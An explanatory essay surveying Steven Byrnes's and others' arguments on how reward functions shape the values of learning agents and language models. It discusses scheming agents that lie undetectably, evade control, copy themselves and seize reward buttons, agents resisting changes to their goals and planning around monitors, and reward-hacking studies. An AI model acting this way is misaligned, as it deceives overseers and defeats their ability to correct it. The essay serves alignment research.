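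The scheme also still needs a value function, which can fall behind when the reward changes. After the complaint, the fitness agent's value function still rates the early walk at 20 and the evening walk at 12, because it learned those values from the old reward. If the agent always picks the walk it rates highest, it keeps choosing the early walk, whose value climbs toward 35, and never finds out that the evening walk is now worth 36. An agent that predicted steps and sleep separately could apply the new weights to its predictions and switch at once, much as the salt-starved rats did. Silver and Sutton favour a world-model that predicts both the consequences of actions and the reward, so the delay would depend on which of those predictions the agent used.

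Byrnes worries less about such errors, since an agent that keeps learning will correct most of them, though the correction comes too late if a plan can't be undone. A commenter, however, expected learned values to be the main problem. The commenter argued that the agent would be too weak to force anyone to give good feedback while its values were forming, so it would more likely learn some strange stand-in for reward.

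Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns early that losing its queen is bad and still discovers when to sacrifice it. He also noted that people enjoy ice cream and video games, which did not exist 100,000 years ago, because they strongly trigger innate rewards. These examples show that a learner can find new sources of reward long after its first values form. But people who refuse addictive drugs show that early values can keep a learner away from a source of reward permanently. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how widely the agent explores.

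### The case for correction by trial and error

Silver and Sutton write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents working alone for long periods will give people fewer chances to step in. But they see safety benefits in learning from experience. An agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. If it had been told to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any attempt by AI to improve itself.

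The first two benefits depend on the agent letting complaints through, and Byrnes doesn't expect an agent to do that if it can plan around them. Silver and Sutton's example works for an agent that makes too many paperclips before it understands how its reward changes, but it is much less reassuring about an agent that already understands this.

One commenter was more hopeful, because specification gaming also ruins products. An agent that writes convincing but worthless papers is no use to a company, so developers may have to solve the problem before agents become very capable. Byrnes thinks developers can easily work around the problem by giving the agent a reward button and pressing it only when they are sure of the result, for example when the money has been in the bank for some time. This would work until the agent could seize the button, and until then a company could profit even from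 an agent that wanted to seize it. The button wouldn't work for alignment research, because people often can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one.

Sutton had replied to Byrnes on X by the day after the critique appeared. His public talks express a more general optimism. In one that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether the threat comes from AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or from our own fear of outsiders. Byrnes answers that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself tries to work out what future AIs will do. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that giving advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. In September 2025 he told a conference that certain people and organizations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). These remarks concern whether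 people should worry about AI at all and don't specify a safer reward function.

Silver and Sutton are both now trying to build agents that learn from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses reinforcement learning with no human data and treats the 2025 essay as its guide, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

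### Who can correct what

| | LeCun | Silver and Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed while the agent runs | The terms of the intrinsic cost | The aim of satisfying the user |
| Learned | The critic, the world-model and the fast policy | The reward network, the value function and the world-model |
| Who can correct the reward | Engineers, by building a new version | Users, by giving feedback |
| Who can correct the value function | Nobody directly | Nobody directly |

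The user can't change LeCun's frozen cost, so the agent has no reason to persuade the user to change it. But the user also can't fix a bad term written by the engineers. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the user can change the reward, so a user could correct a bad one within days, but the agent can also gain by influencing the user.

In both designs, people can correct the value function only by changing the costs or rewards it learns from. But Byrnes sees one advantage in agents with a separate critic. Even if the critic is a trillion numbers that nobody can read, engineers know where it is in memory and what it is for, so they know where to look to find out what the agent values.

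## Proposals for shaping and checking learned values

If an agent has a separate critic, its developers can change the reward that trains the critic, edit the critic directly, split it into parts that are easier to interpret, or adjust how much each part counts while the agent runs. Byrnes has considered all of these approaches and now works mostly on the reward.

### Why rewards for behaviour may teach scheming

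Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) repeats his argument that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce an AI that schemes. A scheming AI, in his sense, pretends to be cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible, even if it never finds one.

The argument is that a reward function based only on behaviour can't punish a lie that nobody detects, so in practice it punishes only detected lies. Suppose a lie gains the agent 0.3, and its developers catch one lie in ten and deduct 1. The lie is worth 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 on average. If the developers raise the deduction to 5, the same lie is worth −0.2 and the agent stops telling it. But a more careful lie, with a 1% chance of detection, is still worth 0.3 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.25. The heavier penalty reduces lying but also trains the agent to prefer the lies its developers are least likely to detect.

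Byrnes expects the agent to start with small violations that it could plausibly explain away. Each time it succeeds, it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is good, until it is willing to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there. He considers eight optimistic replies and rejects them all.

The early part of this story is easy to believe, since the lying agent in the earlier examples stopped minding lies once some went unpunished. The later part is a prediction about how a taste for small deceptions generalizes to enormous ones, and we can't test that prediction with arithmetic.

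### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes thinks people escape this problem because some of their rewards depend on what they are thinking. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being who hates aliens, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect anyone on Earth, and in return Omega saves 100,000 people from HIV, so Byrnes presses it. The offers get worse every day. By the tenth, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses even though nobody would ever find out.

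An AGI with a behaviorist reward function gets a similar series of offers whenever it could break a rule unnoticed, and it learns to accept them. Byrnes turns his offers down because his innate compassion makes the mere thought of the suffering aliens unpleasant. He describes this negative reward as no less real than the pain of a stubbed toe.

Byrnes explains why a learned reaction to absent people could persist even though nothing ever confirms it. On his account, the brainstem has hardwired detectors for things like faces, voices and touch. When another person is present, these detectors train a predictor to recognise when one is thinking about a person. When nobody is present, the predictor's learning rate drops to zero, so it stops changing but still responds to thoughts and triggers rewards.

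Suppose the predictor responds to the thought of a distant friend in pain with a strength of 0.8. If it kept learning at a rate of 0.25, and the detectors signaled "no person here" each time, ten such thoughts would reduce the response to about 0.05. If the predictor's learning is paused, the response stays at 0.8 however many such thoughts occur. The critic still learns from the rewards that the predictor triggers, so harming the friend in secret continues to seem bad.

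Byrnes gives a simpler case in *Reward Function Design*. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for an unseen spider that a person knows is nearby. If the critic alone generalized from the visible spider to the unseen one, it would soon learn that the unseen spider brings no punishment, and people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes. A predictor that feeds into the reward function prevents this.

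This design addresses the drift toward undetected misbehaviour. It is a targeted version of stopping an agent's learning early, and it has the same weakness, because a paused predictor can't correct its mistakes. Byrnes finds it unacceptable either to update the predictor for too long or to stop too soon, and he calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

Byrnes thinks that if an agent learns from reward at all, its reward must depend on its thoughts for it to be safe. This isn't sufficient, because a curiosity reward also depends on thoughts, and he thinks curiosity makes misalignment worse. He doesn't know which rewards of this kind would be sufficient.

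### Sympathy and approval

In July 2026 Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, after four months of work on how to apply his theory of human drives to machines. He imagines that researchers have built a brain-like AGI that is callous and willing to lie, and ask him what reward function to write instead. In this scenario, other groups are at most a year or two behind them.

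He traces much of human social behaviour to four innate rewards, which depend on whom a person is thinking about and what that other person seems to feel.

| | The other person is a friend or idol | The other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| They feel good or bad in general | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure is rewarding | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is rewarding |
| They feel good or bad about *me* | Approval Reward: their admiration is rewarding | Provocation Reward: their anger is rewarding |

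Byrnes would leave the two rewards about enemies out of an AGI. Sympathy Reward by itself would also be dangerous, because an AGI that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin.

Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would counteract this through pride. People can get a little of this reward immediately by imagining how they look to someone they admire, and he suspects that some do so 10,000 times a day. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels slightly proud of wearing them even when alone. Similarly, someone who admires honest people can feel proud of being honest when nobody is watching.

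Pride matters here because an agent can take pride in what it is doing now, as well as in the results. Byrnes compares the goal that humans will *remain* in control with the goal that humans will *ultimately wind up* in control. An agent with the latter goal could seize power for a century and then hand it back, a plan that an agent with the former would reject because humans would lose control in the meantime. He thinks an AGI needs some goals about the future, so he wants it to have both kinds.

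### How the drives could fail in a machine

Byrnes has spent the most time on three possible failures. One is that the AGI cares about the wrong beings. Its sympathy may be so narrow that it cares no more about people than people care about bacteria, or so broad that it spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Better detectors for faces and voices would help only partly, because people also choose whom to sympathize with. Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can feel better by ignoring that person. An AGI with the same drive could learn to do this too, which would turn off its compassion without changing the predictor.

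Another possible failure is that good behaviour depends on the risk of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might think of lies that it couldn't imagine anyone detecting, and then nothing would hold it back. But Byrnes notices that he dislikes getting caught even by people who wouldn't mind the lie, and that he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he's right. He concludes that pride in being honest matters more to him than the risk of exposure. He thinks such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. His evidence is his own introspection, without any experience of having a superintelligence's power.

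The third worry is that the desire for future pleasure outweighs other motives in the long run. An AGI that respects social norms might still gradually nudge those norms toward a world devoted to bliss. Byrnes replies that a far-sighted AGI that took pride in respecting people would notice the pattern and object to it. He adds that unlimited sympathy would override every other motive and a negligible amount would do nothing, so some strength in between must affect the AGI's behavior without dominating it. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that any setting in between is safe, and he admits he doesn't know where to set it.

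### Which virtues the agent is proud of

Developers would also have to influence what the AGI is proud of. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. Bob might become one because people he admires love wine, or he might already love wine, come to admire others who love it too, and then feel proud of being like them.

Byrnes distrusts the proposal to shape an AGI's values by making it want the approval of admired people. Developers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval the AGI wants, but they couldn't choose how it would win that approval. He expects it to learn to seem honest first, because seeming honest earns approval every time, whether or not the AGI is honest.

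Byrnes's favourite plan starts from an existing desire. An AGI could have an innate dislike of confusion and enjoy understanding things. If this grew into pride in finding and sharing the truth, the AGI would tell people what it believed even when they didn't want to hear it. Byrnes would ask this "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" how to protect the world from other, misaligned AIs. He also writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail." He recognises that the nerd resembles himself and that this may be part of the appeal.

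The plan also has practical gaps. Developers would have to find the AGI's concepts of human emotions and connect them to its reward function, and nobody has a full model of those emotions. The AGI could learn sympathy from watching videos, but it would have to talk to people to learn the desire for approval, because the people in a video don't react to the viewer. Byrnes is also unsure how an enthusiasm turns into pride. He used to think it depended on a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which an intelligent machine would soon correct. He now leans toward a mechanism that doesn't require this belief, but he hasn't worked out the details.

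### Writing a value into the critic

Developers could insert the right value by hand instead of hoping that reward produces it. Byrnes described this idea in 2023 in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. He starts with a person whose greatest hero says that the moon is wonderful. If this impresses them enough, they might collect moon-themed cards, apply to become an astronaut and oppose anyone who wanted to blow up the moon. In their brain, the concept "moon" has gained a high value, and so has every thought that includes it.

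Developers could do the same to an AGI, using a concept such as "human flourishing". They would let the AGI learn about the world, find the activity in its network that represents the concept, and edit the critic to give that activity a very high value. Then they would stop or restrict further learning in the critic, so that this value could never fade and no other value could become as strong.

The edit avoids the problem of credit going to the wrong concept, since developers choose the concept themselves. It also removes much of the pressure to exploit loopholes in a reward function. The AGI would have little reason to fool itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, which favor actual flourishing.

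Finding the concept is difficult. Developers might record which neurons are active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but those neurons could represent a person *saying* the words. Byrnes would check by studying what else activates them. A concept like "I am being helpful" is even harder to find, because developers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and an AGI that was only pretending would look the same. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* gives another reason to avoid that target, since what counts as helping people depends on goals that the helper can change.

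The edit also has to come after the AGI understands the concept but before it can hide its thoughts or copy itself elsewhere. The AGI also can't function with only one value, because if everything else scores zero, it has to work out from scratch every time that charging its battery will eventually help people flourish. Byrnes would therefore let useful steps gain value of their own, which again allows means to become ends. Suppose flourishing is worth 10 and each of twelve useful habits is worth 1. If values add up, a plan that uses all twelve habits and helps nobody scores 12, more than flourishing alone. If the critic takes an average instead, the plan scores only 1. Byrnes mentions both adding and averaging in his simple model, and he guesses only that flourishing would have a decent chance of winning.

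John Wentworth made a similar proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", in 2022. Developers would find the part of a trained system that searches for plans and point it at a concept they chose. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the main difference is that Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be separate structures, while Wentworth expects one large structure that contains both. Developers would have more to find under Wentworth's proposal, because the system would not have been built with a labelled critic.

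In 2023 Byrnes called his plan the least bad he knew, and said he couldn't tell whether it would lead to a good future. He has since become more pessimistic, mainly because of concept extrapolation. Even if the plan protects the number attached to "flourishing", the meaning of that concept can change as the AGI learns. He mentioned this problem in 2023, but his plan then was to hope for the best.

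### Predictors as gauges

Developers who don't trust themselves to write a value could at least try to read the values the agent has. A single critic tells them how much a plan appeals to the agent but not why. Byrnes's introductory series points out that a brain-like design could do better, because it can have a separate predictor for each part of the reward. If the total reward is the sum of several terms, the expected total is the sum of the expected terms:

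V = V(approval) + V(curiosity) + …

Each predictor then works as a gauge. Suppose a research agent is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Approval | Curiosity | Total | Total with curiosity at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into another laboratory's computers to see its data | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 1.05 |
| Finish the report its users asked for | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.02 |

The gauges let the developers see that curiosity accounts for almost all of the break-in's score of 6, whereas a single critic would show only the total. The developers could then program the agent to stop whenever curiosity accounts for almost all of a score.

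The gauges accurately show why the plan appeals to the agent, because the agent chooses by those numbers. They are much less reliable as predictions of what the plan would lead to. The agent has never broken into anything, so the reading of 0.5 for approval is a guess based on other experiences, and its users might actually be horrified. This is the inner alignment problem again, with several learned predictors instead of one. The predictors are least accurate for plans unlike anything in training, which is where developers most need them.

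An alarm makes this worse if the agent plans around it. The agent then picks the plan with the highest total among those that set off no alarm, which favours plans whose dangers the gauges don't detect. A gauge also measures only the reward term it was trained on. If the approval term responds to flattery as well as to honest help, even a perfectly accurate gauge will give the same reading for both.

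### Changing the drives while the agent runs

Separate predictors also let developers change an agent's priorities without retraining it. In the last column of the table, the developers reduce the weight on curiosity to a tenth, and the agent switches to the report at once. An agent with one critic would have to relearn the value of each plan from experience, as the fitness agent in the discussion of Silver and Sutton did.

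The body constantly changes the weights on its drives. Hunger makes every plan that involves food more appealing, and lack of salt made rats approach a lever they had always avoided. Beren Millidge, who posts as beren, argues that mammals are in practice very well aligned to basic bodily needs, since people find it extremely hard to ignore them. He concludes that simple control loops can govern a far more complex learning system. He also thinks a fairly simple learner that adapts to changes in reward could produce the results of one of Kent Berridge's experiments without any planning.

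This proposal addresses mistakes in the balance between drives and the delay in correcting them. But changing the weights doesn't remove loopholes from the reward function, such as the one the fitness agent exploited with a paint shaker.

The predictors can also go out of date. Each one learned how much of its reward would follow if the agent kept behaving as it had before. A large change in weights changes the agent's behavior, so some of the old predictions no longer apply. Byrnes thinks the brain's specific predictions mostly fade within seconds or a few steps, so an engineer would also need predictors with a much longer range to redirect a year-long plan.

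Choosing the weights is difficult. In an exchange under *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that people vary in the strength of their drives, and that nearly any drive causes serious psychological trouble at either extreme. He says he wouldn't know how to guess the right strengths without experiments. But an agent that behaved well in a test could behave differently in the world, for example if it felt compassion for other AIs but not for people.

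The agent may also resist changes to its curiosity, as it might resist other changes to its goals. If it is in the middle of a project that curiosity made attractive, it has a reason to stop its developers from making those changes.

### Values that differ from reward and are still good

In shard theory, developed in 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope take a more hopeful view of the gap between reward and value, which has so far mostly looked like a defect. A shard is a learned influence on decisions. Past rewards build it up, and it becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. A toddler who gets sweet juice develops a shard that favours plans for getting juice. Later the child develops other shards concerned with friends, pets or fairness, and what the child does depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

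Turner and Pope describe a mechanism close to Byrnes's but put more weight on its results. Human values don't match the human reward system, and we are glad they don't. A father who turns down a drug that would make him blissful and indifferent to his children has failed to maximize reward, but few people would call this a malfunction. If a mismatch can produce love for one's children, developers could aim for rewards that build some good values early. In a 2022 essay, Turner sketched how this might work for an agent trained to value diamonds. The agent would eventually become smart and reflective enough to manage changes in its own values.

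This is a good reply to the assumption that a mismatch must end badly, but the human example is weaker support than it looks. People judge human values by human values, so we would probably approve of whatever we had ended up caring about. An AGI with a mismatch might be just as content with values that we would hate. Turner's plan also relies on the agent learning good values before it starts to protect the ones it has, and Byrnes expects it to learn approval-seeking and the fear of getting caught first.

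The two sides are not always far apart. In his 2023 plan, Byrnes hoped only that the AGI's other values wouldn't completely override its concern for human flourishing. The plan didn't require that concern to prevail in every conflict.

### Culture or instinct

In *All of beren's Comments + Replies*, Millidge agrees with much of shard theory but thinks human values come from a very long process of social construction rather than from a mismatch with innate reward. Elsewhere he says that the hypothalamus has drives for food but none for morality or empathy, and he thinks this explains why people follow their principles less reliably than their appetites.

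The commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* who credited moral progress to culture and reasoning, possibly Millidge himself, also argues against relying on social instincts. The commenter adds that morality also comes from the advantages of cooperation, even among selfish people. The main example given of reasoning that goes beyond instinct is utilitarianism, which holds that everyone's welfare counts equally, an idea the commenter thinks almost nobody had before the eighteenth century. The commenter would rather have the world run by something with the morality of the AI model Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human, and wants researchers to work out how to turn this mostly verbal morality into a value function.

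Steven Pinker has defended a claim similar to the commenter's point about slavery. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on slavery and the Enlightenment* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Pinker quotes the historian Katie Kelaidis, who writes that nobody before the Enlightenment, including Jesus, Buddha and Socrates, considered freeing all slaves. The blog's author wasn't convinced by Pinker's framing. Kelaidis also writes that great moral teachers had tried for millennia to make slavery less inhumane. If so, compassion for slaves long predated abolition, and people in the eighteenth century became willing to take it further.

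That fits Byrnes's reply that moral movements draw on innate drives. In his view, effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, draws mostly on compassion, while xenophobia draws on other instincts that are just as real. He says it's complicated which of them prevails, and innate drives may not settle it. He also replies that the advantages of cooperation could help keep a society of caring AGIs stable, but wouldn't make an uncaring AGI start to care.

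Byrnes also disagrees about how people absorb culture. He thinks innate drives make them want to, and that they especially copy the habits of people they admire. An AGI without such drives could learn every moral code ever written as mere facts about humans, without adopting any of them. Psychopaths show that this is possible, since they grow up in the same culture as everyone else and can often describe its rules well.

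Another commenter doubts that instinct keeps people decent. They expect at least 1–5% of people to keep pressing Omega's button, and think most people behave because they depend on others and because the police usually catch criminals. As examples of what happens without those restraints, they cite the colonization of Africa and the conduct of the United Fruit Company in Latin America. Byrnes agrees with nearly all of this. He cites human kindness as evidence that a reward function *can* produce it, not that it is common. He once asked a chatbot for rulers whom great power hadn't corrupted, and its suggestions included Marcus Aurelius, Ashoka and Nelson Mandela, but he says he knows little about any of them.

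A third commenter compares training an AGI to raising a child and suggests that the reward function should be only the starting point for a long moral education. Byrnes answers that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities even when different families in the same country raise them. This is evidence against the influence of parents, but it is weak evidence about the influence of culture, because the twins share one. Byrnes acknowledges this limit when he says that a twin of Mandela who had lived among the Yanomami people of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals.

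On this evidence, culture explains much of why moral beliefs differ between centuries, and innate drives help explain why people act on those beliefs at all. Byrnes accepts that AGI developers would likewise have to design both the training environment and the reward function, but he thinks no environment can make up for a bad reward function. He also expects the AGI to keep learning after training, in a world its developers can't design.

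## Whether the argument applies to today's language models

Byrnes's argument is about an agent in which reward trains a separate critic, whose scores determine what the agent does. Language models learn most of what they know before any training with reward, and many never have a critic.

### Imitation first, reward later

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and after that they use reinforcement learning. In 2016 LeCun compared these three kinds of learning to a cake, its icing and the cherry on top. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* applies the comparison to language models, but adds that for agents, reinforcement learning may now take up more than a small share of the computing.

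The reward usually comes either from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. Researchers call the second method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The first stage has no close counterpart in the brain. A language model's prediction of the next token becomes its output, but a child who can predict what her mother is about to say still has to work out how to move her own mouth to say it. Byrnes thinks that people and animals cannot imitate in the direct way a language model does.

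It also conflicts with Byrnes's premise that only experienced reward changes what an agent wants. He can read about cocaine without starting to want it. But a language model trained on thousands of stories about people who seek out cocaine will tend to continue a new story the same way, even though no reward is involved. In his own milder example, a model continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. He says completions like this can turn into real goal-seeking actions once the model can use tools.

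### Training without a critic

Some reinforcement learning methods for language models, such as PPO, do train a critic. A popular alternative called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) doesn't. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the others:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

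The group average replaces the critic's estimate of how much reward to expect. But it applies to one question, and the training program discards it afterwards. Developers therefore have no stored valuations to inspect, and there is no critic that could assign the wrong value to an unfamiliar plan.

If all eight answers are wrong, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing. This can happen often when the reward scores only the outcome. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), such a reward gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps.

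GRPO also gives a pointless detour in a right answer the same credit as the step that solved the problem, much as the idea of the café would gain value if Byrnes happened to think of it while eating cake. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual setup for this training is so simplified that it doesn't quite need reinforcement learning methods.

A language model trained with GRPO has an actor but no critic. Goal misgeneralization is still possible, because an actor can learn a wrong goal by itself, as the one in CoinRun did.

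### What could take the critic's place

The model's own judgment of a plan is one candidate. In theory, an agent that has learned to act perfectly reveals its valuations through its choices. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from this relation:

log(probability of an action) = (value of the action − value of the situation) / τ

Here τ sets how random the agent's choices are. Suppose τ is 1 and an agent tells the truth with probability 0.9 and lies with probability 0.1. The logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.2, so the agent values telling the truth about 2.2 units more than lying. Xu and colleagues offer this only as motivation. A real language model is far from the ideal, and it may give an action a high probability just because people often write about it.

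They then looked for value estimates inside real models. They used the TD rule to train a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked nearly as well with less than 1% of the units in a layer as with all of them, even before the model had written any of its answer.

To test whether the model used these units, Xu and colleagues set the most important 1% to zero, in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.6%. In a test on one layer, the model's recall of facts hardly changed, so the damage seemed specific to reasoning. A second small group of units tracked the TD error, peaking when the model made unexpected progress and dipping when it made a logical mistake.

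This looks a lot like a critic that nobody built on purpose, but the probe estimates the model's chance of getting the answer right, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. A student can know that she will probably fail an exam whether or not she cares about passing. The researchers also call the zeroing experiments preliminary, partly because the chosen units overlap with units that are unusually active anyway.

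A learned reward model is the other candidate, and it can misgeneralize. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), one reward model served as the true reward, and others learned to predict its preferences. A language model wrote several answers, and the researchers kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. Having more answers to choose from sometimes lowered the true reward of the chosen one, even when the training labels contained no errors. This is the same problem as with the best-looking plan, because a wider search finds more of the scorer's mistakes. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that narrow harmful training can also make a reward model's preferences bad in unrelated areas, with little loss of general ability.

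Developers can combine a reward model with a program that checks answers and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Beren Millidge points out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) that the language model is still trained to maximize whatever the combination outputs, so the difficulty becomes how well the reward model and the monitor generalize.

In Byrnes's terms, though, a reward model corresponds to the reward function. It scores answers during training, and the finished language model usually runs without it. A bad reward model can teach a language model bad values, but developers who inspect the reward model will find out what they rewarded, which may differ from what the language model learned.

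### Byrnes's case for imitation

Byrnes applies his argument to agents that choose their actions by reinforcement learning and search, not to today's language models. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) claims that an AI has only two practical ways to find impressive actions. It can imitate people who know what to do, or it can search for actions that achieve a goal, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. He thinks that consequentialism makes an AI ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent this, but that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation.

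He also thinks imitation has a limit. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry with nobody to copy, and he thinks language models as we know them couldn't. He argues that any change that let them do this would have to draw on consequentialism, which would also make them ruthless.

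A commenter replied that a perfect imitation of people would also invent writing, so the box shows only that current models imitate people badly. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate how Joe changes over that month well enough to learn a field that doesn't exist yet. He supports this claim about what models fail to learn from text mostly with thought experiments.

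In July, Byrnes set out the evidence about training in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. A model that imitates text learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it may write thousands of tokens for a single score. He estimates that even if RLVR used half of the computing power in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He originally wrote that each hour of reinforcement learning should add far less to a model's *capabilities* than imitation does, but changed "capabilities" to "information content" after a reader asked why companies would then spend so much on it.

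Byrnes also cites the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A typical RLVR reward does nothing to keep this reasoning in readable English, so he would expect heavy reinforcement learning to turn it into gibberish, but it is still mostly readable. A commenter objected that a mathematician's notes can be in ordinary language even when the thinking behind them is new. Byrnes accepted that models may have learned some new ways of thinking, but not that RLVR had transformed the models.

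Several papers also found that models without RLVR could solve many of the same problems if they had enough attempts, in one case up to about a thousand. Byrnes warns that all of these studies are out of date and used weaker, openly available models. A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that reinforcement learning can find solutions the original model would never reach. Byrnes isn't convinced, because RLVR could produce the same result just by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, which is too low to observe in any experiment. If RLVR raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time.

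This is a fair answer to the claim that the solutions were new, but it is less reassuring about safety. A dangerous plan whose probability rises from practically zero to 36% is a new danger, whether or not the plan itself counts as new.

The amount of information is also a poor measure of what matters for alignment. One commenter pointed out that a model's goals might take very little information to specify, whereas facts irrelevant to safety, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, add to the total. Byrnes largely agreed, but added that imitation shapes goals too. So even if he is right about the 0.01%, a small amount of reinforcement learning could have a large effect on what a model pursues.

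### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Two months after Byrnes's July post, AI settled a problem open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a computer-verified proof that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds in finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours, writing roughly 130 billion tokens.

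The announcement doesn't explain how much imitation or reinforcement learning went into the model, so it is hard to say which was responsible for the result. Some of the ideas came from people. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach of applying a smooth force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. But about 100 of them had already solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, with no outside force.

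The search method accounts for part of the result. OpenAI assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, encouraged them to try various approaches, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful findings between groups. This kind of selection would help a model however it had been trained. To separate the effect of the search from that of reinforcement learning, someone would have to give the same tools and 88 hours to a version of the model from before its reinforcement learning.

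Byrnes had already described how he would fit such results into his view. In a February interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said that Olympiad problems are supposed to be original, but that models have seen tens of thousands of similar ones and the number of techniques is limited. In July he added that mathematicians can understand recent AI proofs using concepts they already know or can learn from textbooks. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

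The Navier–Stokes proof makes it hard to argue that language models can't go beyond what people know, since no person knew the answer. It doesn't show whether they could keep building new fields on top of one another for centuries. If imitation produced the proof, imitation goes further than Byrnes's account suggests. If reinforcement learning and search produced it, language models are already closer to the agents he worries about, and his reasons for leaving them out of his argument are weaker.

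### Reward, a proxy or the task

A model trained with rewards could come to pursue the task its developers intended, a proxy that usually goes along with reward, or the reward itself. High scores in training are consistent with all three, as in Turner's example of the red goal.

When the reward measures exactly what developers want, training can improve the result they want. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes models that learned to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. With an exact reward, 150 training steps raised the average score on unfamiliar cases from 0.731 to 0.871, though this result comes from only two runs. With flawed rewards, the models learned to exploit the flaws. One reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and a model learned to cite eight features where three would do.

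*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a model answered questions about charts and the reward depended only on the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. These cases are clear examples of specification gaming. They show that behaviour moves toward what the reward measures, but they don't show whether a model has learned a habit of citing too many features or the goal of getting a high score, because both would produce the same behaviour.

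Better record-keeping won't solve this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a complete record of training, including every answer, label and gradient. Suppose the checking program accepts answers A and B. Both may be correct, or B may be a wrong answer that exploits a flaw in the program. Training proceeds identically in either case, so developers can't tell from the record which is true. They need another way to find out whether the answers are right.

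Even perfect labels may not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with some tests, one of which was wrong. A model can cheat by writing code that recognises the wrong test and returns the answer needed to pass it. When prompted to pass the tests even if that meant cheating in this way, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time.

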